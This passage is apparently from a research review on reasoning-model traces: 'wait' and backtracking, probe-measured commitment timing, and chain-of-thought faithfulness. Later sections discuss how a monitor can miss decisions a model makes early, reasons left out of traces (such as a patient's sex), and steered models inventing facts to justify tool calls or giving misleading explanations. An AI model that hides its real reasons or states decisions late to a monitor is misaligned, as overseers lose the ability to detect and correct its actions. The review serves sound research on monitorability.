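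Problem difficulty has a similar effect within a task. Hard problems produce more reconsidering and more wrong answers, even if the reconsidering does no harm. In mathematics, comparing traces of the same problem shrinks the raw gap from 18 points to 8.3. The gap shrinks from 38 points to 8.3 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 18 to 5.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. On the crosswords, the remaining difference favours traces with a shift but is well within the range of chance.

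The paper also gives two incompatible figures for how often DeepSeek-R1 shifts on MATH-500, a set of competition problems: 0.00–0.25% in the main text and 4.7–5.2% in the tables. The higher figures are probably right, because the tables include counts, such as 188 of 4,000 traces. But even the higher figures are hard to compare with other work on R1. The procedure cut each trace to 4,096 characters before searching it, and the prompt included an instruction to use no more than 750 tokens. R1 solved only about half of the problems, far below its usual score, so these were not typical R1 traces.

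### When a trace has already gone wrong

Even a comparison within one problem doesn't show that reconsidering lowers accuracy, because there is more reason to reconsider after a mistake. Suppose a model solves the egg problem 100 times. In 80 traces it multiplies correctly, never reconsiders and answers 43. In the other 20 it multiplies incorrectly and writes "46". It then writes "Wait" in ten of those traces, correcting the mistake in six, and answers 41 in the ten where it doesn't reconsider. Overall, 60% of the traces with "Wait" are right, compared with 89% of those without it. Yet after a mistake, reconsidering raised the success rate from zero to 60%.

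To test whether reconsidering helps, researchers have to prompt a model to do it. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* let a model answer and then queried it again with the added text "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On MATH-500, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. But the experiment had no control in which the model tried again without any suggestion of doubt, so some of the gain may come from the second attempt itself.

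The benefit also varies between models. The same treatment raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 6.0 points and lowered Llama 3.1 8B's by 4.2. Aneesh and colleagues included a neutral control, a follow-up message asking their chemistry model to review its answer. Compared with that control, telling the model that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, lowered accuracy by 3.7 points after the first stage of training and by 9.2 after the last. Asking it to consider alternatives more than doubled its use of backtracking phrases but didn't improve accuracy. The model had learned to produce these phrases on request without usefully checking its answer.

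### Fewer stated revisions in confident traces

Accuracy is indirect evidence of whether a stated revision reflects real uncertainty. Boppana and colleagues compared such revisions with the answer their attention probe predicted. They used Gemini-2.5-Flash to mark the steps where R1 backtracked, had a sudden realization or reconsidered something, but they don't report how often its labels were wrong. They counted a trace as high-confidence if the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. Of R1's 522 traces on MMLU-Redux, 215 met this threshold.

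The high-confidence traces contained 0.020 stated revisions per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. GPT-OSS 120B had higher rates overall but a similar contrast, with 0.053 in the high-confidence traces and 0.096 in the others. So models seem to reconsider less when their confidence in an answer is high throughout.

The twofold difference doesn't support the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that these revisions appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading. R1's overall rate was 0.038 per step, which implies that the high-confidence traces, where the probe never dropped below 90%, contained about 28% of the steps and 15% of the stated revisions. In these cases, the favoured answer stayed the same despite the stated reconsideration.

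Question difficulty could also produce this contrast, even if stated revisions didn't track the model's doubt within a question. Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and all traces are equally long. Easy questions lead to high-confidence traces 80% of the time, and hard questions 20% of the time. Traces contain 0.01 stated revisions per step on easy questions and 0.05 on hard ones, whatever the probe's reading. The overall rates would then be 0.018 in high-confidence traces and 0.042 in the others, close to what Boppana and colleagues found. In this example, "wait" is more common on questions that make the model unsure, but it doesn't help identify which traces of a given question are uncertain. Sampling many traces per question would distinguish the two possibilities.

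Token entropy, another measure of uncertainty, is less consistently related to shifts. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* compared shifts with the average entropy of a trace's tokens, again within problems. When entropy was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a shift were about twice as high on the crosswords but 42% lower in mathematics. This may not contradict the probe results, because token entropy also reflects uncertainty about wording.

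### Why the choice of window changes the order

The readout should change before a stated revision if the revision reports a change that has already happened inside the model, and after it if writing the revision causes the change. To look for either order, Boppana and colleagues checked the ten steps after each event. They counted a jump whenever the probability of the probe's top answer changed by at least 20 points between two steps.

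They found no consistent order. In R1's traces on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a jump as in windows without one, while jumps were hardly more common after a stated revision. On GPQA-Diamond, R1 showed neither pattern clearly. For GPT-OSS on MMLU-Redux, the association held in both directions. Reconsiderations appeared in 59% of windows after a jump and 35% of the others, and jumps also tended to follow stated revisions. The results changed substantially when they varied the window length or jump size.

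To see why the length matters so much, suppose every jump leads to a "wait" exactly four steps later and unrelated "waits" appear at random in 3.8% of steps.

| Length of window | Chance of a "wait" after a jump | Chance without a jump | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 7% | 7% | 1.0 |
| 10 steps | 100% | 32% | 3.1 |
| 50 steps | 100% | 86% | 1.2 |

The link is perfect in all three rows, but the short window ends before the "wait" appears, and the long one nearly always contains an unrelated "wait". If the delay varies from trace to trace, no single window length will work for all of them. Long windows also make it harder to tell which event came first. Suppose a model writes "wait" at step 10, the probe jumps at step 13, and the model writes "wait" again at step 16. A ten-step window records both that a jump follows a "wait" and that a "wait" follows a jump.

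Another difficulty is that a rise from 60% to 85% on the same answer counts as a jump. The analysis therefore tests whether stated revisions coincide with changes in confidence. A test for internal revisions would have to use only the steps where the top answer changes and stays changed, and there are far fewer of those.

### The same words after commitment

Scalena and colleagues divided each trace at the commitment boundary, the step with the largest rise in confidence, instead of using windows. On each side, they counted the sentences with a word such as "wait", "but", "check" or "let's" among their first three words. Using only the opening words excludes mid-sentence phrases like "we must wait 10 minutes". They did this for three models on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of science questions.

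The words were about equally common before and after the boundary. "Let's" was somewhat more frequent before it in two of the models, but no word shifted in the same direction in all three. A "wait" by itself therefore barely helps to tell whether the model has settled on its answer. Gemma typically reached the boundary after 13–23% of its reasoning, so at equal rates roughly four-fifths of its "waits" would come after it.

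Their list is broad, and "but" and "let's" often open ordinary steps. A judge that read the whole passage might find a difference that the opening words don't show. Hwang and colleagues found such a difference between an early "wait", after which the model reworks the solution, and a late one, after which it re-checks the solution.

These findings are compatible with those of Boppana and colleagues. A model may reconsider more often on a question it finds hard, even long after its answer has stopped changing. Traces with many stated revisions would then tend to be the uncertain ones, as the probe results suggest, even though most of those revisions left the answer unchanged. The number of "waits" in a trace could therefore help indicate how uncertain the model was, even if a single "wait" doesn't show that the answer changed at that point.

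### Clusters of backtracking

The timing of stated revisions may still help predict whether a trace will succeed. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) studied 6,000 traces by Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 competition mathematics problems. They had the same model, with its reasoning mode switched off, score how strongly each line of a trace backtracked. They counted each line that scored above a threshold as an event, and grouped events less than about 500 words apart into the same burst.

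Correct traces often backtracked early. On the 2024 problems, with a fairly low threshold, the first event typically came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and 3,000 in wrong ones. The difference was much larger at the end of the trace, where events made up 4–5% of lines in the last twentieth of correct traces and 21–25% in wrong ones. Correct traces averaged just under two bursts of two or more events, and wrong traces almost five. Rezazadeh and Davoodi conclude that an early, isolated repair is often part of successful reasoning, while late and repeated reversals suggest that the reasoning is going wrong.

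The difference at the end seems too large to ignore, but the evidence for clustering itself is weaker. In correct traces, 70–73% of events fell in bursts, and in wrong ones 92–93% did. Frequent events produce such figures even when they are scattered at random. If events occur at random once every 1,000 words on average, the chance that an event has no neighbour within 500 words on either side is 37% (e⁻¹), so 63% fall in bursts. At one every 400 words, that chance is 8% (e⁻²·⁵), so 92% fall in bursts. Backtracking may simply be more frequent in wrong traces, with no extra tendency for one reversal to set off another.

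Difficulty also complicates these averages, because wrong traces come disproportionately from hard problems. Rezazadeh and Davoodi measured position as a fraction of each trace, which removes differences in length but not in difficulty. Length alone also predicts correctness well. Discarding every output longer than 12,000 words raised the accuracy of the rest from 73.2% to 80.6% on the 2024 problems. Because the study did not measure the model's answer partway through, a late burst could come from a model that keeps switching answers or from one that keeps doubting the same answer.

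### Inserting doubt into a trace

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested whether expressed doubt changes what a model does next. He asked four non-reasoning models with 7 to 15 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems in numbered steps and rate their confidence after each one. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first wrong step in each trace. The errors were the models' own, unlike the planted errors in most recovery experiments.

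The models' confidence ratings hardly changed when they made mistakes. Average confidence at the first wrong step was between 95% and 99.9%, depending on the model. Confidence fell by 10 points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors.

Theron then cut traces right after the wrong step, replaced the model's ratings with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. Both conditions used the same format, a control that the prompted reconsideration on MATH-500 lacked. The 10% rating increased the share of correct final answers by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points. It also increased backtracking language, for example from 17% to 34% of Llama's continuations.

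He repeated the test on sound steps. In another version, he told the models to re-examine their work whenever their rating was below 50%, and the table shows the results of that version. The first two columns give the share of continuations that backtracked after a rating of 10%, and the last two compare accuracy after a rating of 10% with accuracy after a rating of 95%.

| Model | Backtracked, wrong step | Backtracked, sound step | Accuracy, wrong step | Accuracy, sound step |
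|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.7% | 42.0% | +15.0 points | −5.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.3% | 91.7% | +15.9 points | −22.8 points |
| Mistral-7B | 29.5% | 23.7% | +2.5 points | −11.0 points |
| Phi-4 | 83.5% | 83.5% | +35.0 points | about −9 points |

The models backtracked almost as often after sound steps as after wrong ones, so they were responding mainly to the inserted number and the instruction. The backtracking still changed final answers, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Phi-4's loss of correct answers could be due to chance, but the other three models clearly gave up some correct solutions.

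Inserting doubt therefore pays only if the tool that decides when to do it is right often enough. If Δₑ is the gain on wrong steps and Δₛ the loss on sound ones, the share of its alarms that must be correct is at least

π = Δₛ / (Δₑ + Δₛ)

For Llama in the table, this is 22.8 / (15.9 + 22.8), or 59%. For Qwen it is only about 28%.

In one of Theron's control conditions, Phi-4 used backtracking language much more often but did not reach the correct answer more often. The model nearly always rated itself at 100%, so even a rating of 95% was unusual for it. When Theron inserted a 95% rating after a wrong step, without the extra instruction, backtracking language rose from 0.5% to 20.5% of continuations. The share of correct final answers was 3.0% with the model's own rating and 2.0% with the inserted one.

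### Testing a single "wait"

None of these comparisons shows what effect a particular "wait" had in a trace that a reasoning model wrote unaided. Measuring the answer just before and after the word doesn't show this either, since the answer might have changed at that point whatever the model wrote. In the base-16 problem described earlier, the resampled answer shifted well before the model noted the conflict between its two results, so searching for where the model acknowledged a conflict would have placed the change too late in the trace.

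Random sampling provides a better comparison. Suppose researchers cut the egg trace after "so Ana has 41 whole eggs" and let the model continue 100 times. Perhaps 30 continuations begin with "Wait", and 27 of those end on 43. The other 70 begin differently, and 35 of them end on 43. All 100 continuations start from the same problem, the same earlier mistake and the same model states, and only chance determines which word comes next. So the difference between 90% and 50% estimates the effect of writing "Wait" at that point on the answer, with a standard error of about 8 points. If both groups ended on 43 equally often, the word would have had no effect on the answer.

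Bigelow and colleagues already made the necessary comparison by resampling from alternative tokens, though they used GPT-3.5 and didn't single out words of reconsideration. Repeating it at many "waits" in reasoning traces would show how often the word affects the answer, and whether it has less effect after the commitment boundary. The comparison would miss cases where the model has already detected its mistake and would correct it whichever word came next. "Wait" would then have no effect of its own, even though it correctly marks a change of answer.

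## What the timing of commitment shows about faithfulness

Whether early commitment shows that a model's reasoning is unfaithful depends on what "faithful" means, and people use the word for at least three different claims. Researchers often take early commitment as a sign of unfaithfulness. If a readout settles on the answer 43 a quarter of the way through a trace, the rest of the trace can look as if it was written only for show.

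### Timing, dependence and reasons

| Claim | What it says about a trace | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The text shows when the model's answer formed | Compare a readout with the point where the text first states the answer |
| Dependence | The answer depends on the text | Change or remove text and see whether the answer changes |
| Reasons | The text gives the considerations that determined the answer | Change a consideration in the question and see whether the answer and the stated reasons change together |

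A trace can misrepresent when a model settled on its answer and still give the real reasons for it. Li and colleagues describe a 14-billion-parameter model that was asked which of five runners had the greatest average speed. The lens probability of the right answer, Evelyn, was 0.97 from the first step. The model then worked out the runners' speeds over ten more steps, all correct, and concluded that Evelyn was the fastest. Nothing in the text suggests that Evelyn was the likely answer from the start. But if her probability was high because she ran a long way in a short time, the calculations give the real reason. The final answer may also have depended on the calculations, since a different result might have changed it.

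Early commitment is direct evidence only about timing. To get from there to dependence, researchers have to interfere with the text.

### Damaging the text before and after commitment

Scalena and colleagues took gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025 and changed a share of the numbers in each trace by up to 5 in either direction. They then forced the model to answer and counted how often its answer matched the original one.

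| Share of numbers changed | Before the boundary, later text deleted | After the boundary, earlier text intact |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is uneven. When the researchers damaged text after the boundary, the model could still read an undamaged solution that was enough to produce the answer. When they damaged text before the boundary, they also deleted everything that came later, which left the model no undamaged text to use. The results therefore show that the model can do without the later text when the earlier text is sound. Testing whether the later text can make up for damage would require changing the earlier numbers and leaving the rest of the trace in place.

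The later text also affected the answers, since 28% of them changed when half of its numbers were wrong, even though the solution before the boundary was intact. The model may have copied some answers from that text. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, corrupting the last third of a worked solution lowered a small model's accuracy by 76 percentage points if the solution ended with an explicit answer, but by only 4 points without that final statement. If gpt-oss-20b had always copied the last number in its trace, its answers would have stayed the same about 80% of the time with 20% of the numbers changed, and 50% of the time with half of them changed. The actual figures are higher, so it can't have relied on the last number alone, but occasional copying could explain the answers that changed.

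Li and colleagues replaced whole steps instead of numbers. They used 1,733 traces in which only their detector for confabulated steps had fired. This detector flags a step when the lens reading is stable but disagrees with the text. They replaced one flagged step with text of the same length from another trace and had the model answer again. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Replacing a neighbouring step or a random one lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

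That difference is statistically significant but small. Most traces survived the loss of any single step, presumably because they contain the same information elsewhere. The average also hides opposite effects. Replacing a stable step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA, a logic test with made-up words, and raised it by 9.7 points on a task of tracking shuffled objects. Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change, if as many become wrong as become right.

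In another test, Li and colleagues cut traces at a stable step and forced the model to answer. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than when they cut at a random step. But for each trace they picked the stable step where the lens gave the correct answer its highest probability, and a random cut can fall before the model has solved the problem. The advantage over a cut one or two steps away was 2.8 points, and it disappeared on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond.

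Zhao and colleagues tried to allow for repeated information by measuring each step's effect twice. Both times they compared the model's confidence in its final answer when the step was intact with its confidence when they had altered the step's numbers:

necessity = the difference when all earlier steps are intact

sufficiency = the difference when the numbers in all earlier steps are altered too

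score = (|necessity| + |sufficiency|) / 2

Suppose a correct solution to the egg problem ends with the check "4 × 12 is 48 and 48 − 5 is 43". Altering the check would hardly matter, because the earlier lines already give 43, so its necessity might be 0.01. If the earlier lines were wrong but the check was intact, it might still lead the model to 43, giving a sufficiency of 0.59. The check's score would then be 0.30, although it would seem unimportant if we measured only necessity.

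Even by this more generous measure, many steps had almost no effect. On competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's. Some of these low-scoring steps were checks. In one example, the earlier text contained altered numbers. The model's check was correct, but the model did not use it and gave a wrong answer.

### Why a successful check looks idle

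The argument from early commitment to unfaithfulness is roughly that text after commitment contributes nothing to the answer, because the answer has stopped changing. On this view, a trace that goes on checking and doubting after commitment gives a false picture of how the model reached its answer.

The second step is the weak one, because a check that finds no error leaves the answer alone but might have changed it if there had been an error. Suppose a model has the right answer in 95 of 100 traces and then checks them all. The checks correct three of the five errors and never change a right answer. In 97 traces the answer stays the same and the check appears to have no effect, yet checking has reduced the number of errors from five to two.

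The definition of commitment adds to the problem because it almost guarantees that checking after commitment never changes the answer. Only checks that changed nothing can come after commitment. In the three traces where the check caught an error, the readout changed at that point, so the commitment came at the check or later.

Li and colleagues answered this objection by arguing that real verification would sometimes lead to a revision, which never happened during the steps they classed as confabulated. But their detector would have excluded any check that overturned the answer. The labelling instructions in *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) have a related flaw. They count a step as an unsuccessful repair whether it confirms a correct result or misses a real error. A model that rarely makes mistakes would therefore score badly however well it checked.

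Evidence on how well models check their work is mixed. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents that work through a computer's command line. The agents checked nearly every finished solution. When a check reported an error, it was right 93% of the time, but when it reported no error, it was right only about 52% of the time. These agents can run programs, so their checks may draw on information that a purely written check lacks.

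Models may be particularly bad at finding their own errors. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged answers to questions about medical images. The odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own, even though it saw the answer in a fresh context with no source given. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* found that models wrote about as much after a correct first step as after a wrong one, which suggests that they write much of the later text whether or not they need it.

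Yet extra checking can change answers. Li and colleagues added "Wait, let me verify each step" to finished traces and let the models continue. Average accuracy rose by 0.7 to 20 points, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 8B went from 0% to 40% on GPQA-Diamond, but 0% is far below chance for questions with four options, so part of the gain may have come from giving answers in a readable form. Its accuracy on PrOntoQA fell from 87.5% to 65%.

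### An experiment that could decide

To find out whether a check is idle, researchers have to give it something to find. They could cut a correct trace just before the check and make a second copy in which the solution contains an error and arrives at 41. From each copy, the model would either write its own check or continue with neutral text of the same length, and then answer. The results might look like this invented example:

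| | Model writes a check | Neutral text instead |
|---|---|---|
| Solution gives 43 | 99% answer 43 | 99% answer 43 |
| Solution gives 41 | 60% answer 43 | 10% answer 43 |

The bottom row shows that the check raises the chance of correcting an error by 50 percentage points, though the top row alone would suggest that it does nothing. If both figures in the bottom row were 10%, the check would have no effect. The same would be true if both were 60%, because the model would recover just as often without it.

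The model has to write a new check for each copy, whereas Zhao and colleagues kept the original check. They therefore tested whether a model uses a correct result already in the text, rather than whether it would have found the error. They also forced an answer straight after the check, so the model could not follow up on a problem. Von Recum and colleagues let models continue after planted errors, but had no condition that prevented checking.

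The model's own errors would be better than planted ones, because models can respond differently to the two. If a model solves a problem 100 times and reaches 41 in ten traces, those ten could supply the bottom row. Researchers would need many such problems, and the model might catch fewer errors than it would if they were planted, because it tends to accept its own mistakes.

### What early commitment hides from a monitor

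The question matters in practice because AI developers want to use monitors, which are people or models that read a trace for signs of misbehaviour. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is whether a monitor can use the trace to detect misbehaviour. A trace can be monitorable without being faithful in every sense.

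Boppana and colleagues warn that when a model commits to an answer early, a monitor that reads only the text may lag behind the model or misjudge its state. They suggest that training explains this. Rewarding correct answers tends to keep the text relevant and mostly accurate, but does not encourage a model to be brief or to state its answer as soon as it has one.

How much a delay between making a decision and stating it matters depends on what the monitor is for. Suppose an agent settles on deleting a file at step 2 and first mentions it at step 30. A monitor that reads the whole trace before the agent acts can still prevent the deletion, but one that reads each step as it is written detects the decision 28 steps late. Someone who later wants to know why the agent deleted the file may find only arguments that it wrote after deciding.

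Not every trace has such a gap. The text and the readouts matched more closely on hard science questions than on recall questions, at least for DeepSeek-R1. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) resampled traces for problems where a model has to choose one of several valid solutions. The typical trace was 40–80% complete, depending on the model and task version, before 90% of continuations reached the same solution as the original.

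### When a task requires written reasoning

Scott Emmons and colleagues gave a more general reason for optimism in 2025. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes its next token, so it has to work through some problems in text. If harmful behaviour requires working through such a problem, a monitor should be able to read the reasoning. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) repeated the original hint-based experiment on eleven models and found broadly the same pattern.

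They also found that a task can require written reasoning from one model but not from another. They measured this need as accuracy with a chain of thought minus accuracy without one. For multiplying long numbers, the difference was large in most models but never more than 12 percentage points in Claude Opus 4.8. The protection that Emmons and colleagues describe could therefore weaken as models learn to do more without written reasoning.

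If a model answers more accurately after writing out its reasoning, that doesn't prove that the content of the reasoning matters. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* cites experiments in which models did better on some tasks after producing meaningless filler such as "...". Each extra token gives a model more computation, so writing text can improve its answer even when the content of the text doesn't affect it.

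Even text that a model needs can leave out a reason. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, had models diagnose thyroid disease from patients' symptoms, laboratory values and other details. They counted reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the diagnosis without it. They then compared how often the model reached the diagnosis when the prompt included a detail, such as the patient's sex (p₁), and when it didn't (p₀):

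minimum share of diagnoses influenced = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If the model reaches the diagnosis in 50% of traces with the detail and 40% without it, the detail must have influenced at least 20% of the diagnoses in the first group. At least 20% of the traces that led to those diagnoses should therefore mention its influence. In the experiment, sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses that required reasoning, and one clinical detail influenced at least 24%, but the traces almost never mentioned either influence. These traces meet the dependence criterion, at least in the sense that the model couldn't have given the answer without writing, but they fail the reasons criterion because they omit something that influenced the answer.

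Bürger and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the parts of a task that need written reasoning from those that don't. A model may need text to convert laboratory values into familiar units, then take the patient's sex into account in a single step without mentioning it. The patient's sex could also slightly bias many steps. They expect monitoring to become reliable only when a factor requires a long run of consecutive computation devoted mainly to it. This is still a hypothesis, and a model could in principle write unrelated text during such a run.

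They also conclude that these failures can't be rationalization, since the model couldn't have given the diagnosis before it began to reason. That rules out an answer fixed before the trace started, but the model could still need the first fifth of its trace to reach a diagnosis and then spend the rest defending it. Forcing the model to answer at several points along the same traces would show how often that happens.

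Across 35 combinations of five models and seven tasks, Li and colleagues found a correlation of −0.42 between lens-text agreement and the accuracy gained from reasoning. They suggest that reasoning may be most useful where its text is least informative about timing, but the correlation depended on a single planning task, ProsQA, and was +0.09 without it.

The ProsQA results are puzzling because models scored near zero without reasoning and over 94% with it, yet in one trace the lens gave the answer a probability above 0.8 at the first step, with more than 30 steps left. One step may have been enough, or the lens may have been reading a fragment that several candidate answers share, since the task uses made-up words such as *impus* and *wumpus*. If it was reading a shared fragment, the low agreement would be weak evidence about when the model committed.

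### Explanations that predict behaviour

Text can also be informative about reasons whatever its timing. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation helps others predict what it will do next. A model might decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain its decision. Five other models then predicted its decision about a similar patient who differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

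gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. Across 18 models and 7,000 question pairs, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. The overall result also held when the predictors read reasoning traces instead of explanations written for users.

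The order of answer and explanation was randomized, so some of these explanations came after the answer. Evidently, an explanation written after a decision can still contain information about what the decision was based on. This is another reason not to conclude that a model's stated reasons are false just because it committed to an answer early.

In the same experiment, between about 6% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five predictors got the model's next decision wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. With the sexes reversed, it swerved into the men. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that such tests suit language models poorly, because the same model can give different answers and explanations to the same question.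 Some failed predictions may therefore reflect random variation. Repeating each question would show how many, but Mayne and colleagues collected only one answer per question.

Recent proposals say developers should keep measuring monitorability. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes a chain of five conditions that monitoring depends on and proposes an indicator for developers to publish for each. One condition is that written reasoning exists and is necessary for complex tasks, which would no longer hold if models moved to reasoning without text. How well monitoring works also seems to depend on where an influence acts. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* cites a benchmark, MonitorBench, on which monitoring worked less well when an inserted cue mainly affected the final response than when an added condition shaped the intermediate reasoning.

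## Telling rationalization from reasoning

Suppose someone adds "My teacher says the answer is 41" to the egg problem. The model favours 41 from its first step, writes an argument that ends on 41 and never mentions the teacher. If the teacher's remark determined the answer, the argument is a rationalization. A forced answer or a probe should then settle on 41 before the text has given any grounds for it. If the trace includes "Wait, let me check that", the belief update at that point should be close to zero. If a researcher deletes the argument and asks for the answer, the model should still give 41.

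A model that can immediately do the sum shows the same pattern without the teacher's remark. It favours 43 from the first step, doesn't change its preference after "Wait", and still answers 43 when every line of its reasoning is deleted. A belief update of zero is especially weak evidence of rationalization, because a check that finds no error also leaves the belief unchanged. Testing for residue of an abandoned answer wouldn't distinguish the two models either, because neither has abandoned one.

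The two cases differ in what caused the early answer. If the boxes held 10 eggs, the model that did the sum would switch to 35. The rationalizing model would stay at 41, but it would switch to 39 if the teacher said 39. Researchers have to change the question to find the cause, because the answer comes equally early in both cases.

Deleting parts of the argument can even make unfaithful reasoning look more faithful than faithful reasoning. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) tested one standard score on 633 traces from two models, which human annotators had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The score deletes each step in turn and averages the change in the final answer's probability. Researchers usually take a low score as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. The score had an AUC of 0.349, where 0.5 is chance. Among traces with correct answers,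 deleting a step changed the probability by 0.23 on average if annotators had judged the trace faithful, and by 0.41 if they had judged it post hoc.

Angdembay and colleagues suggest that if a model really solved a problem, it can solve it again without the deleted step, while a rationalized answer depends on the text written to support it. The annotators probably knew which answers were correct, and this may have affected their labels. But the score was just as misleading when the comparison included only correct answers.

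### Answers that a probe can read before the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso tested whether a model's answer could be predicted before it started reasoning. They gave four yes-or-no tasks to five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they recorded the model's internal state at the colon. They then subtracted the average state for questions the model went on to answer "no" from the average for those it answered "yes", which gave a direction. On a new question, the similarity between the model's state and this direction predicted the answer.

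They also replaced the reasoning with "..." in 50 correct responses for each model and task and counted how many answers changed. The ranges below cover the five models.

| Task | Probe AUC | Answers that changed without the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% |
| Is the action socially acceptable? | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% |
| Is the statement about sports plausible? | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% |
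| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% |

Reasoning helped most on logical deduction, in the last row, where it raised one model's accuracy by 24 percentage points. The low AUCs there suggest that the models often reached the answer while reasoning. Yet deleting the reasoning left most answers unchanged. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the probe's AUC was 0.69, but none of the 50 answers changed. The probe may have missed an early answer, or the model may have worked out the answer only when prompted for it. In the second case, deletion would leave the answer unchanged even though the model had not committed to it early.

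Models can also abandon an early answer. The researchers had GPT-5 slightly edit the reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer. On the anachronism task, where the probes were nearly perfect, the models then changed 52–78% of their answers.

Steering along the probe's direction flipped answers more often than steering equally far in random directions. When steering produced a wrong answer, the model often either invented a false premise, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, or drew a conclusion that didn't follow from its true premises. One model correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then judged that same claim implausible.

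Cox and colleagues argue that inventing a suitable premise requires intact reasoning, so the steering can't simply have damaged the model. But in a sample of 200 wrong answers that steering had produced, a judge model found both a false premise and an unsupported conclusion in 108, which looks more like general damage. The researchers also take the unsupported conclusions as a sign that the answer can bypass the written argument. They acknowledge, however, that they may have changed the answer directly, because they also steered the tokens that state it.

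The results were much weaker for the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even there steering flipped hardly more answers than random steering did. Cox and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model's answer depends more on the text it writes. The steering method may also be poorly suited to this model because the model sends each token through only some of its components.

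### Steering a model's choice to use a tool

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) excluded GPT-OSS 20B from their steering experiments for that reason. They found larger effects in two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service. Linear probes predicted the decision before the first reasoning token, with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on the When2Call and BFCL benchmarks.

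The AUC dropped early, about 5% of the way into the reasoning, and was nearly perfect by the end. The drop could mean that the model had begun to reconsider, or only that single-token probes miss a decision encoded at earlier tokens, as they seemed to in DeepSeek-R1.

The researchers then steered the models toward or away from a tool call, using 100 examples for each direction. They report that steering flipped 7% to 79% of decisions. The table gives the results at the strongest setting with reasoning switched on.

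| Model and benchmark | Calls prevented | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so the effect wasn't due to the size of the push.

The reasoning often defended the new choice. In one case, the user wrote "play baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play the song, but with steering it reasoned that the correct action was to set the volume to 100, and did so. Two judge models classified how the steered responses differed from the originals. Where the judges agreed, 156 of 161 induced calls but only 4 of 88 prevented calls involved invented facts or a constraint that the model noticed and dismissed. In the prevented calls,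 the models mostly deliberated longer, wavered or argued fluently for the other choice.

The task may explain much of this difference. The induced calls came from cases where the model had originally decided against using a tool, often because no tool fitted or the user had left out some detail. To make the call anyway, the model had to invent whatever was missing. It didn't have to invent anything to decline a call, so these counts don't measure a general tendency to rationalize.

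Steering also flipped more of Qwen3-4B's decisions with reasoning on than off. On When2Call, it induced calls in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without. If the decision were already final and the reasoning only commented on it, turning reasoning on should have made little difference. Steering acted on every token, so some of its effect probably came through the reasoning text. The experiment shows that these models can defend an imposed choice, but it doesn't measure how often they defend their own early choices.

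### Predicting the decision from the prompt alone

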